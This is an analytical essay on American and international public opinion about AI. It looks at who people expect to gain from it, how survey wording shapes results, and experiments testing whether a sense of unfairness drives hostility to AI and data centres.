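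## What people believe about who gains from AI

In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% said the reverse. Roser points out that this ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

An October 2026 poll comes closer to measuring hostility rather than worry. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society and 42% think it good. Critics also felt more strongly, since 17% called AI extremely bad and only 2% called it extremely good. Both polls used probability samples.

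### A jump in 2023 and an unclear trend since

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked nearly the same question six times:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

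Almost all of the change came between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. The owners of AI companies have become much richer since then, but the share of Americans who are mainly concerned has hardly changed. The question may miss changes in how strongly people feel, though, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times.

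Other polls suggest that opinion of AI has worsened in the past year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll that asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

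Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Americans have clearly been more negative than positive since 2023, but it's hard to say whether they are more negative now than they were then.

Americans' views of AI also vary by use. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys that asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas over the next ten years. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. For the economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one, and for jobs the figures were 12% and 58%. Expectations were worst for privacy, at 6% and 69%. Americans evidently have concerns about AI that have little to do with who profits from it.

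### Who Americans expect to benefit

In June 2026, Ipsos asked who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work in its *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026). The respondents were a probability sample of 1,533 Americans who had a job or wanted one.

| Who will benefit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16% |
| Mostly business owners and executives | 35% |
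| Owners, executives and workers equally | 27% |
| Mostly workers | 5% |
| Only workers | 1% |
| Nobody | 14% |
| No answer | 3% |

Groundwork Collaborative, the progressive group that commissioned the survey, emphasised the imbalance. Its report *AI at Work* (2026) says that 51% expect only or mostly owners and executives to benefit, while 6% expect only or mostly workers to benefit. Both figures are correct, but the answers can also be grouped by whether workers gain anything. People who said "mostly" owners presumably think workers will get something. Together with those who chose an equal split or favoured workers, they make up 68% of the sample. Only 30% think workers will get nothing, either because owners will take everything or because nobody will benefit.

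The "business owners" in this question are mainly employers, such as the owner of a restaurant chain that uses AI to plan shifts. A respondent who resented Nvidia's shareholders had no obvious answer. The question also leaves out what people gain from AI at home, so the answers can't show whether they notice their consumer surplus.

In May 2026, YouGov asked a broader question about how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Only 8% said very likely and 28% somewhat likely, while 64% thought it unlikely. "Everyone" is a demanding standard. If AI raised the incomes of nine people in ten but put the tenth out of work, many economists would call the gains widely shared, even though not everyone had benefited.

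The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) reported in June that fewer than one in three Americans think AI will make ordinary people richer. Some of the rest may expect it to make ordinary people neither richer nor poorer.

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, as do many of the polls about distribution. Pollsters using probability samples have asked similar questions less often, but with similar results. In the ABC News poll, 54% saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 51% said that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Only 7% expected it to narrow the gap, while 16% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure.

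### Loaded questions and weakly held views

*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a Blue Rose Research slide deck based on online panels, reports that 64% of respondents in December 2025 agreed that things in America are "rigged for the elite", while 26% said things were mostly fair. The question was about the country in general and didn't mention AI, though the result is sometimes presented as a finding about AI.

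The wording also pushed people towards the first answer. Choosing it meant agreeing that the system is rigged, big corporations and the wealthy follow their own rules, and only they can get ahead. The alternative was that things are mostly fair for everyone and hard work pays. Someone who thinks the rich get special treatment but hard work usually pays off had no suitable answer except "not sure". In the same survey, only 43% ticked a milder statement, that the very wealthy seem to play by different rules. That figure may be too low, because people often skip items in a long list, but the difference is large.

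The deck has an even clearer example of how wording affects results. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, but when it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. A campaign could cite the first result as evidence that Americans fear AI, or the second as evidence that they are evenly split.

In March 2026, Blue Rose asked how far people trust leaders in government and technology who say that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone. It found that 36% trusted the statement and 56% did not. People seem to doubt the claim itself and not just the speakers, because when YouGov asked a question that named no speaker, the share who thought gains for everyone at least somewhat likely was also 36%.

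Americans have little confidence in businesses or political parties to handle AI. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 23% trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

Labow's article also provides a check on the opt-in polls, because all three pollsters asked about the pace of AI. In the probability sample Labow describes, 64% said AI was moving too fast, compared with 71% in YouGov's poll and 57% in Blue Rose's. Blue Rose had many more undecided respondents. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were 66%, 71% and 67%. Opt-in panels therefore seem good enough to show what most Americans think about AI, provided the question is fair.

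Many people who agree that the gains will be uneven may not think about it much. When Blue Rose ranked 39 issues by importance to voters in January 2026, AI came 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. When Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* let people answer in their own words, about one in five mentioned either job losses or wealth concentrating among AI's owners, far fewer than the majorities who agree that wealth will concentrate when a pollster suggests it.

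### People's own jobs and everyone else's

Americans are more hopeful about AI's effects on themselves than on the country. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, 8 points more than said it was good for society. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. In the Ipsos survey, 36% thought AI was having a positive effect on their line of work and 28% a negative one. But when asked to choose whether AI would make things better or worse for workers in the economy as a whole, 67% chose worse.

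These answers can be consistent with each other. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people would be right to predict fewer jobs, and nine in ten workers could still be right that their own job was safe. Someone who is doing well can also worry about a daughter who is about to graduate. But the gap suggests that many people base their view of who gains on something other than their own experience, perhaps the news or what they already thought about big companies.

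### Age, party, income and use of AI

Young adults are the hardest group to interpret because they are the most negative about AI in probability samples but were the most hopeful in YouGov's poll that everyone would gain. In the ABC News poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In YouGov's poll, however, 45% of young adults said gains for everyone were at least somewhat likely, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 or over.

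Perhaps young people dislike AI mainly because they fear for their jobs. In the YouGov poll, 60% of them were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on. Alternatively, the poll's opt-in panel may misrepresent young people, as such panels often do. The 45% figure is doubtful because YouGov also found that under-30s were the most optimistic about AI in general, whereas Annenberg's probability sample found them the least positive about its impact on the country.

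The differences between the parties are easier to interpret:

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Pew Research Center) | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News) | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| Economic gains for everyone are very unlikely (YouGov) | 48% | 31% | 17 points |
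| High risk that AI will increase inequality (ABC News) | 66% | 36% | 30 points |

Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about the risk of inequality from AI than about whether AI is bad for society. The two ABC News questions allow the fairest comparison because the same people answered both. At least 11% of Republicans in that poll called AI bad for society without seeing a high risk of inequality, so they must have had other objections. The word "inequality" may also put off some Republicans, since Democrats use it more. The parties might disagree less if asked whether ordinary people will get their share of the gains.

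Rich and poor Americans have similar expectations about AI's effect on inequality, but the rich are more likely to expect to gain from AI themselves. ABC News found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of more inequality. But Quinnipiac found that 52% of people in households earning over $200,000 were excited about AI, compared with 29% of those in households earning under $50,000. Fox News (2026) found that 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably. Groundwork Collaborative reports a similar divide by education, with 46% of workers with a college degree expecting AI to improve their own job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education.

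People who use AI a lot view it more favourably. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively and 9% positively. Among heavy users, 29% expected a negative effect and 29% a positive one. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, but people who dislike it also avoid it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

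Using AI does not seem to make people more confident that its gains will spread. In Pew's survey, 55% of chatbot users said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, compared with 47% of non-users. Education may explain part of this difference, because graduates use AI more and were also more likely than non-graduates to expect a wider gap (62% to 46%).

### What enthusiasm abroad does and does not suggest

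Ipsos's 2026 international survey found more enthusiasm for AI in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America. Much of the world uses chatbots from the same few American companies, with the same rich founders, so the difference suggests that Americans' hostility is not an automatic reaction to the technology or to who owns it.

But enthusiasm doesn't show that people in these regions expect a fair share of the gains. Someone in a town with few doctors may be delighted by a free chatbot that answers medical questions and still assume most of the profit will go to California. People whose incomes rose quickly as new technology arrived may expect the same from AI. They could be wrong, since Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI might stop poorer countries from using cheap labour to catch up, as they have in the past.

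International survey results are also harder to compare than national ones. Where many people lack internet access, an online survey mostly reaches richer, better-educated city dwellers, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the population. Cultures also differ in how readily people agree with a statement or choose the end of a scale. These answering habits could entirely account for a gap of a few points between two countries, though a consistent gap between whole regions is harder to dismiss.

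Researchers have also studied these regions much less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI. About 28% covered the United States, 8% China and 6% India, and only a tenth compared several countries. To learn whether Brazilians or Indonesians expect the gains to be shared, pollsters would need to ask probability samples in those countries a question like the one about owners and workers.

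### How executives and investors see it

Business leaders are much more positive about AI than the public. The business newsletter Modern CEO reported a poll by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what Americans want from companies. In that poll, 90% of corporate leaders and 94% of investors expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, compared with 66% of the public. The 66% is surprisingly high next to the 42% in the ABC News poll who called AI good for society. People may be more hopeful about the next five years than about AI today, or the two polls may have reached different kinds of people. The gap between the groups is therefore more informative than any one group's figure.

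The public, corporate leaders and investors also disagree about jobs, though less than it first appears. About a third of the public expected large-scale job losses within two to three years, compared with 13% of corporate leaders and 10% of investors. But 55% of the leaders and 68% of the investors expected fewer entry-level positions and higher skill requirements, which may also make it harder for young people to find a first job.

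Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* reports that 63% of the public and 67% of institutional investors and analysts think companies should reinvest AI-driven profit gains in workers. Corporate leaders had other priorities, with 72% choosing research and development and 54% choosing returns to shareholders. Research could eventually help workers too, for example by leading to new products that need people to make them. The public's suspicion still looks reasonable, because the people who will decide how to use the profits do not put workers first.

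Most of these leaders presumably run companies that buy AI rather than build it. Altman and Amodei, who lead two companies that build it, sound closer to the public on this question. They are much more confident than most Americans that AI will create enormous wealth, but neither assumes the wealth will spread by itself.

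## Whether a sense of unfairness causes hostility to AI

Most Americans doubt that AI's gains will reach everyone, and about half are pessimistic about the technology. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, thinks resentment of the people behind AI drives much of the hostility to it. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), she defines *AI populism* as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". She says AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI on an unwilling public to lay people off and watch them more closely. They may find ChatGPT handy or accept that driverless taxis are a little safer, but that does not change their opinion of AI.

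Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo has a similar theory. He noticed in polls that dislike of AI crossed age and party lines, and wondered how much of it was "anti-oligarchic sentiment", meaning resentment that a few enormously rich people make all the big decisions about a technology that will change everyone's life. But he cautioned that what makes sense to people who follow politics closely has "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment".

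Sun and Marshall describe a complaint about power as much as money. Psychologists distinguish distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what, from procedural fairness, which concerns how people make decisions. Someone may resent AI because a few shareholders will collect the profits, or because nobody asked the public whether it wanted AI. A yearly dividend would help with the complaint about profits but not the one about being left out of the decision. Sun points out that most people don't know anyone who works in AI and can't influence how it develops, so they use whatever leverage they can find, such as opposing a data centre.

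### Other reasons to dislike AI

Sun quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's simpler theory that people judge a technology by what it does to their incomes. Weavers fought the power loom because it did their work, whereas the telescope let astronomers do something new and put few people out of work. On this theory, a translator would resent a chatbot that took her commissions even if all the profit went to charity.

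The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, offers five explanations that he thinks reinforce each other. One, similar to Sun's, is that people associate AI with tech oligarchs and expect it to concentrate wealth. Another is the industry's own predictions, such as Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 20%. Krugman thinks executives made these predictions partly to impress investors and partly to scare businesses into buying. His other explanations are that many people use AI only because an employer or a search engine gives them little choice, that data centres take up land, water and electricity, and that technology companies had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT existed.

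Large fortunes don't seem to be enough to cause hostility. In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and only 17% said negative, even though the founders of Google and Facebook were already among the richest people in the world. By 2022 that goodwill had gone. Krugman attributes the change to the harm done by social media and to companies making their products worse. If he is right, part of today's hostility to AI is an older distrust of the companies that sell it.

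People also fear AI for reasons that have little to do with companies. GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll in rich and emerging countries, including Japan, Nigeria and Brazil, in which the most common fears included job losses, misuse by criminals and humans losing control of advanced AI. Marshall lists higher prices for electricity and computer memory among the reasons for the backlash, and people may object to those prices without ever having thought about who owns AI companies.

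The explanations are hard to separate because the same message can support several of them. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sun said that people in AI spread the belief that anyone without shares in a frontier developer will have no economic leverage in future. A listener could take this as a threat to her job or as proof that the system is unfair. Sun also describes a 20-year-old suspected of firebombing Altman's home, who had written about the risk of human extinction and called AI executives "almost nothing like you".

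### How strongly the two opinions go together

In May 2026, YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone, how worried they were that it would replace jobs they or their families depend on, and whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. The answers allow doubts about shared gains to be compared with fears about jobs.

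| Group | Share of adults | Pessimistic about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gains for everyone unlikely | 64% | 69% |
| Gains for everyone at least somewhat likely | 36% | about 19% |
| Very worried about jobs | 25% | 74% |
| Somewhat or slightly worried | 51% | 48% |
| Not worried at all | 24% | 35% |
| All adults | 100% | 51% |

YouGov did not publish the 19%, but it follows from the other figures. The doubters make up 64% of adults and 69% of them are pessimistic, so pessimistic doubters are about 44% of all adults. Since 51% of adults are pessimistic, the remaining 7% of adults must be among the 36% who think shared gains are likely, and 7 out of 36 is about 19%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 16% to 22%.

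The gap between doubters and everyone else is therefore about 50 points, while the gap between the people most and least worried about jobs is 39. Even 39 is too high for a fair comparison, because it leaves out the half of the public in the middle. If we compare the very worried with everyone else, the gap falls to about 30 points.

Neither opinion explains all the pessimism. About one pessimist in six isn't worried at all about the jobs their family depends on, and about one in eight thinks everyone will probably gain.

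The comparison is also uneven. Expecting AI to benefit everyone is already much of what it means to be optimistic about its effect on society, so people's answers to those two questions would tend to match regardless of what they thought about fairness. The question about their family's jobs is less closely related to the question about society. Doubting that AI will create "economic gains that benefit everyone" also isn't necessarily a belief about distribution, because someone who thinks AI is a bubble that will produce no gains would also call that outcome unlikely.

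### What else could produce both answers

A third factor might make people both doubt that gains will be shared and feel pessimistic. Party can't explain much of the gap in pessimism between doubters and everyone else, although Democrats are more doubtful and more pessimistic than Republicans. Among Democrats, 59% are pessimistic, compared with 46% of Republicans. Even if every doubter were a Democrat and everyone else a Republican, party alone would produce a gap of only 13 points.

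General gloom could explain far more of the gap in pessimism about AI between people who doubt that the gains will spread and everyone else. Suppose half of Americans are gloomy, and 95% of them doubt that the gains will spread while 90% are pessimistic about AI. In the cheerful half, the figures are 33% and 12%. Suppose also that neither opinion affects the other within each half. Then 70% of all doubters would be pessimistic, compared with 17% of everyone else, a slightly larger gap than the real one. This result requires a very deep division in the population, so gloom probably accounts for only part of the gap. But an existing dislike of AI could divide people just as deeply, and that would produce the same pattern.

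Some survey measures combine suspicion about profits with discomfort about technology, so they can't show which matters more to people's attitudes to AI. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults and found that concern about AI was related to people's experience with chatbots, their trust in science and how cautious they thought society should be about innovation. They also cite earlier research in which "techno-skepticism" strongly predicted attitudes to AI. The statements used to measure it included one that new technologies are more about profits than about improving lives, and another that new technologies make the respondent uncomfortable.

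Young people should help show whether attitudes to AI depend more on beliefs about shared gains or on fears about jobs, because they are more likely than older people both to expect shared gains and to fear for their jobs. They were relatively optimistic in the YouGov poll, which suggests that beliefs about shared gains matter more, but they were hostile in probability samples, which fits the job explanation better. Pollsters would need to ask one random sample of young people about shared gains, job fears and their view of AI before the results could show which explanation is right.

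### Whether unequal countries fear AI more

If unfairness causes hostility, people in more unequal countries should be more suspicious of AI. In *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, Shoss and Ciarlante tested a version of this prediction with 13,294 workers in the 28 countries that were in the European Union in March 2017. Interviewers had asked the workers how far they agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs and that they will destroy more jobs than they create. Shoss and Ciarlante combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4.

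The score rose by 0.03 for each extra point on a country's Gini coefficient, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Workers in a country 10 points more unequal would score 0.3 higher, a little over a third of the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ from the average). The estimate accounts for education, politics, national income per person and whether workers thought a robot could do their own job, so it doesn't simply reflect workers' fear for their own jobs. The link was about as strong for people who considered themselves upper class as for those who considered themselves working class.

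People who thought class inequality was important in their country also saw AI as a bigger threat. This belief is closer to a sense of unfairness than the Gini coefficient is, but the correlation was only 0.11, so differences in one answer account for about 1% of the variation in the other. All differences between countries together accounted for only 10% of the variation in how threatening people found AI.

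With only 28 countries, it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as weaker unions or less generous unemployment benefits in the more unequal ones. National patterns may also have changed since 2017. Workers in richer countries saw slightly less threat from AI that year, but AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes newer research in 38 European countries that found the belief that AI replaces workers to be especially common in economically developed ones. Both studies measured fears about jobs, and a person can expect AI to destroy jobs but still welcome it because she also expects it to cure diseases.

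### What people want after reading about AI and jobs

Experiments are better at establishing causes, and most have varied what people are told about AI and jobs. The largest, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A randomly chosen group read nothing about AI's effects, and the rest each read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one said that both were possible.

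Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. They could also agree to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the group that read nothing.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
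| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want action but not more likely to sign anything. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, which might explain why parties had avoided the subject. But a politician who wanted to campaign against AI could fairly conclude from these results that a pessimistic message would not make people less willing to sign.

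About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only roughly 3% did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer made any detectable difference to policy views. With about 750 people in each group, the follow-up could have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, but one short text clearly doesn't have a large and lasting effect.

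Two other results bear on the unfairness theory. The statements didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so something else must have changed their policy views, probably concern for other workers. Support for redistributive policies, such as a basic income or a higher minimum wage, also rose by a similar amount whichever statement people read. It rose slightly even among those told that AI would create jobs and raise productivity, so people can apparently want to share the gains without being angry at AI.

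Other experiments focused on the threat to workers' own jobs. Battiston and colleagues describe one by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers a video of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. This affected support for policies that hold the technology back, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. When Golin and Rauh told workers the probability of job loss in their occupations, it did change their views on taxes and handouts. The workers also said they were more likely to join a union, but no more likely to retrain. The effect was mostly among people who had underestimated the risk.

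The results differ, but these experiments show that telling people about a threat to jobs can change what they want governments to do, including about AI. There is no comparable evidence for the unfairness theory, mainly because few people have tested it.

### Distrust of government as a result of AI

Distrust of government may explain hostility to AI, since people who think politicians are useless won't expect them to regulate it well. Beliefs about AI can also affect how people see government. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaced workers were less satisfied with democracy than those who thought it created work, even after allowing for their politics and attitudes to technology.

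They then ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others about one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. Because the experiments compared the two futures with each other, the hopeful text may have raised trust as much as the gloomy one lowered it.

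So when a survey finds that people who distrust the government also dislike AI, their beliefs about AI may have caused some of the distrust. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the experiments did not examine the psychological mechanism behind this effect. Readers might have felt that a democracy that allows mass layoffs is unfair, or merely that it is incompetent.

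In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (2025), Inglese set out to track this process using repeated surveys of British voters from 2017 to 2024 and data on job vacancies. One of his hypotheses is that people become less likely to think society is fair when AI makes it harder for them to find work. If so, worse job prospects could cause both a sense of unfairness and hostility to AI, even if neither causes the other.

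### What happens when people use AI

Dislike of the products is the easiest rival explanation to test, because researchers can ask people to use them. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, but most rarely or never used them. Each person had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. Only a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT.

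Afterwards, the people who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. On average they were no more afraid of losing their jobs, even though they had just seen it do office work. The experiment shows that using AI improves people's opinion of it for at least half an hour, whereas earlier surveys could show only that heavy users like AI more than other people do.

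Participants in the experiment learned nothing about who would profit from AI, so attitudes can change a good deal without that information. The effect of 5 to 10 points is small next to the 50-point gap in the YouGov poll, but it came from about half an hour's experience, while the gap reflects all the differences between doubters and believers.

The participants who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government help, especially with training, and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't. If so, someone can become more worried about how AI's gains will be shared while coming to like the technology more. Critics who campaign for redistribution might then have supporters who like AI.

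Sun's AI populists may respond differently, because by her definition usefulness doesn't matter to them. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, before the issue became so political, and its participants had all chosen to open an account. They were also paid twice the survey company's usual rate, unlike workers whose managers tell them to use AI or lose their jobs. Repeating the experiment with people who think AI is an elite project would test Sun's description directly. If their opinion of AI improved as much as everyone else's, that would show usefulness does matter to them.

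### Experiments that come close to varying who gains

No published experiment seems to have changed only what people believe about who gains from AI and then measured their overall opinion of it. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. In November 2023 they showed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians a video about ChatGPT and described a company that had started using it. Some randomly chosen respondents also learned how the technology could benefit particular types of workers. This information hardly changed what they expected AI to do to wages, prices or profits, so the experiment can't show how changing those expectations would affect their attitudes to AI.

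The survey was more informative about which beliefs go together. Borwein and colleagues found four groups of people with similar expectations. The largest, 37.5% of respondents, thought that only firms would gain, with AI raising profits while replacing workers, lowering wages and giving consumers worse goods at higher prices. Another 33.5% expected AI to make workers more skilled and products better, 17% mostly didn't know, and 12% thought it would change very little.

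People who thought only firms would gain were more likely than the optimists to want AI taxed and regulated. They were also more likely to want less immigration, which suggests a broader fear of competition for jobs. Their hostility to AI could come from the losses they expected, from the contrast between those losses and firms' profits, or from both.

In 2023 the Americans in this group leaned towards Donald Trump. By 2026 Democrats were more likely to doubt that everyone would gain. The surveys asked different questions, but the change makes sense, because Trump's administration had allied itself with the AI companies in the meantime. If voters were partly following their parties, their beliefs about who gains can't be the original source of their hostility.

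Beliefs can be easier to change than they were in that survey. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) asked Germans and Americans about automation and digital technology. A majority thought these would cost jobs overall and increase inequality, but only a quarter were worried about their own prospects. A random group then received scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market, and became less worried. But the findings changed people's views on both jobs and inequality, so we can't tell from this experiment which belief matters more. The findings also had opposite effects on which policies people wanted, depending on their earlier beliefs.

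Some researchers have studied fairness more directly, but as something to explain rather than as a cause of hostility to AI. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, designed an experiment in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States to see how information about costs and benefits affects whether people think a firm's decision to automate is fair. Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, asked 750 people to choose between ways of dividing incomes, and varied whether the original differences came from AI. That comparison can show whether people treat AI fortunes differently from other fortunes, but not whether they are hostile to AI, because people might want to tax AI fortunes heavily and still like the technology.

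Ladreit found that American respondents did not see automation as particularly unfair to workers. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) found that voters gave less support to politicians' promises to protect workers when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring. Perhaps people can find someone to blame when a factory moves abroad but see a new machine as nobody's fault. If so, the fame of a few AI billionaires could change attitudes by giving people someone to blame for automation too.

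### The trials registered in 2026

Two American trials registered in 2026 look relevant, though neither has posted results. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), Bottan and Preuss of Cornell University planned to question 1,500 people. A random half would read that AI may raise the returns from owning businesses, software and data centres, and that such assets belong mostly to richer households. This is almost exactly the information people would need to be given in a test of the unfairness theory.

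Respondents answer the questions about regulating AI before they read about ownership, then give their views on wealth inequality and taxes on capital. The trial can therefore show whether news of concentrated ownership makes people want to tax capital, but not whether it turns them against AI. It should be more informative about jobs, because at the start of the survey some respondents watch a video about technology replacing workers and others watch one about technology making workers more productive.

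In the other trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), Wang of Villanova University asks 600 to 800 people to think about an economic group they belong to, a cultural group, or neither. They then say which AI policies they support and divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. If thinking about economic identity makes people give more to organisations that fight inequality, that would suggest economic grievances are easy to activate, but it wouldn't show whether beliefs about who profits from AI had caused those grievances.

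### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would give all respondents the same description of a future AI system, including what it can do, how many jobs it replaces, how much it lowers prices and how safe it is. Only the final paragraph would differ. In one version a few hundred shareholders receive the profits, and in another every citizen receives an equal yearly payment. Researchers would then ask respondents for their overall judgement of AI and give them real money to donate to a group that promotes AI or one that opposes it.

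People who read about the payment might like AI only because they expect a cheque. A third version could send the profits to hospitals in poor countries, which would share the gains without paying the respondent. If this improved opinions as much as the payment did, fairness would be a better explanation than self-interest. Another version could leave the profits with shareholders but let voters decide what the system may do, to test Sun's and Marshall's complaint about power. The researchers should also vary the number of jobs lost, so that they can compare the effect of fewer layoffs with the effect of a fairer split of the profits in the same group of people.

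If about 57% of people call AI bad for society, the experiment would need roughly 1,550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points. Researchers would also need to check that readers believed the text, which was a problem for Borwein and colleagues, and question them again a few months later.

Suppose the version with payments persuades 20 in every 100 readers that the gains will spread, and the share who are pessimistic about AI falls by 4 points. If the text worked only by changing that belief, about one in five of the people it persuaded stopped being pessimistic. Persuading all the doubters in the YouGov poll, who are 64% of adults, might then reduce pessimism by about 13 points, from 51% to 38%. If instead the belief caused the entire 50-point gap, persuading them all would reduce pessimism to 19%. Committed critics of AI would probably be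 harder to persuade than the readers who changed their minds in the experiment, so the actual fall might be less than 13 points.

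## How hostility shows in votes, protests and local disputes

People can tell a pollster that AI is bad for society and then do nothing about it. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, most of those who promised to sign a petition never did. Votes and protests take more effort than survey answers, so they are a useful check on how serious the hostility is. They tell us less about its cause, because someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking of her electricity bill, billionaires or both.

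### Opposition to data centres

An October 2026 ABC News poll found that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. Majorities of Democrats (81%), independents (76%) and Republicans (58%) opposed a local data centre. Opposition was somewhat higher in rural areas (78%) than in cities (69%).

More Americans oppose data centres than dislike AI. Since 42% called AI good for society, at least 8% must hold that view and still oppose data centres. Opposition falls by only 6 points when the data centre is in another state, so many opponents must object to more than living near one. Their objection need not be about who profits, since a distant data centre can raise electricity prices across a region. Concern about AI's effect on the environment is also growing, according to the Associated Press'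 *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (2026).

The share of Americans who would oppose a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 41% in July, according to a Politico poll cited in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026). Politico and ABC News asked different questions, so their figures of 41% and 72% are not comparable.

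Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 data center projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) counts 16 projects that developers stopped in the third quarter, twice its count for the second. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) values the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much higher total for the year.

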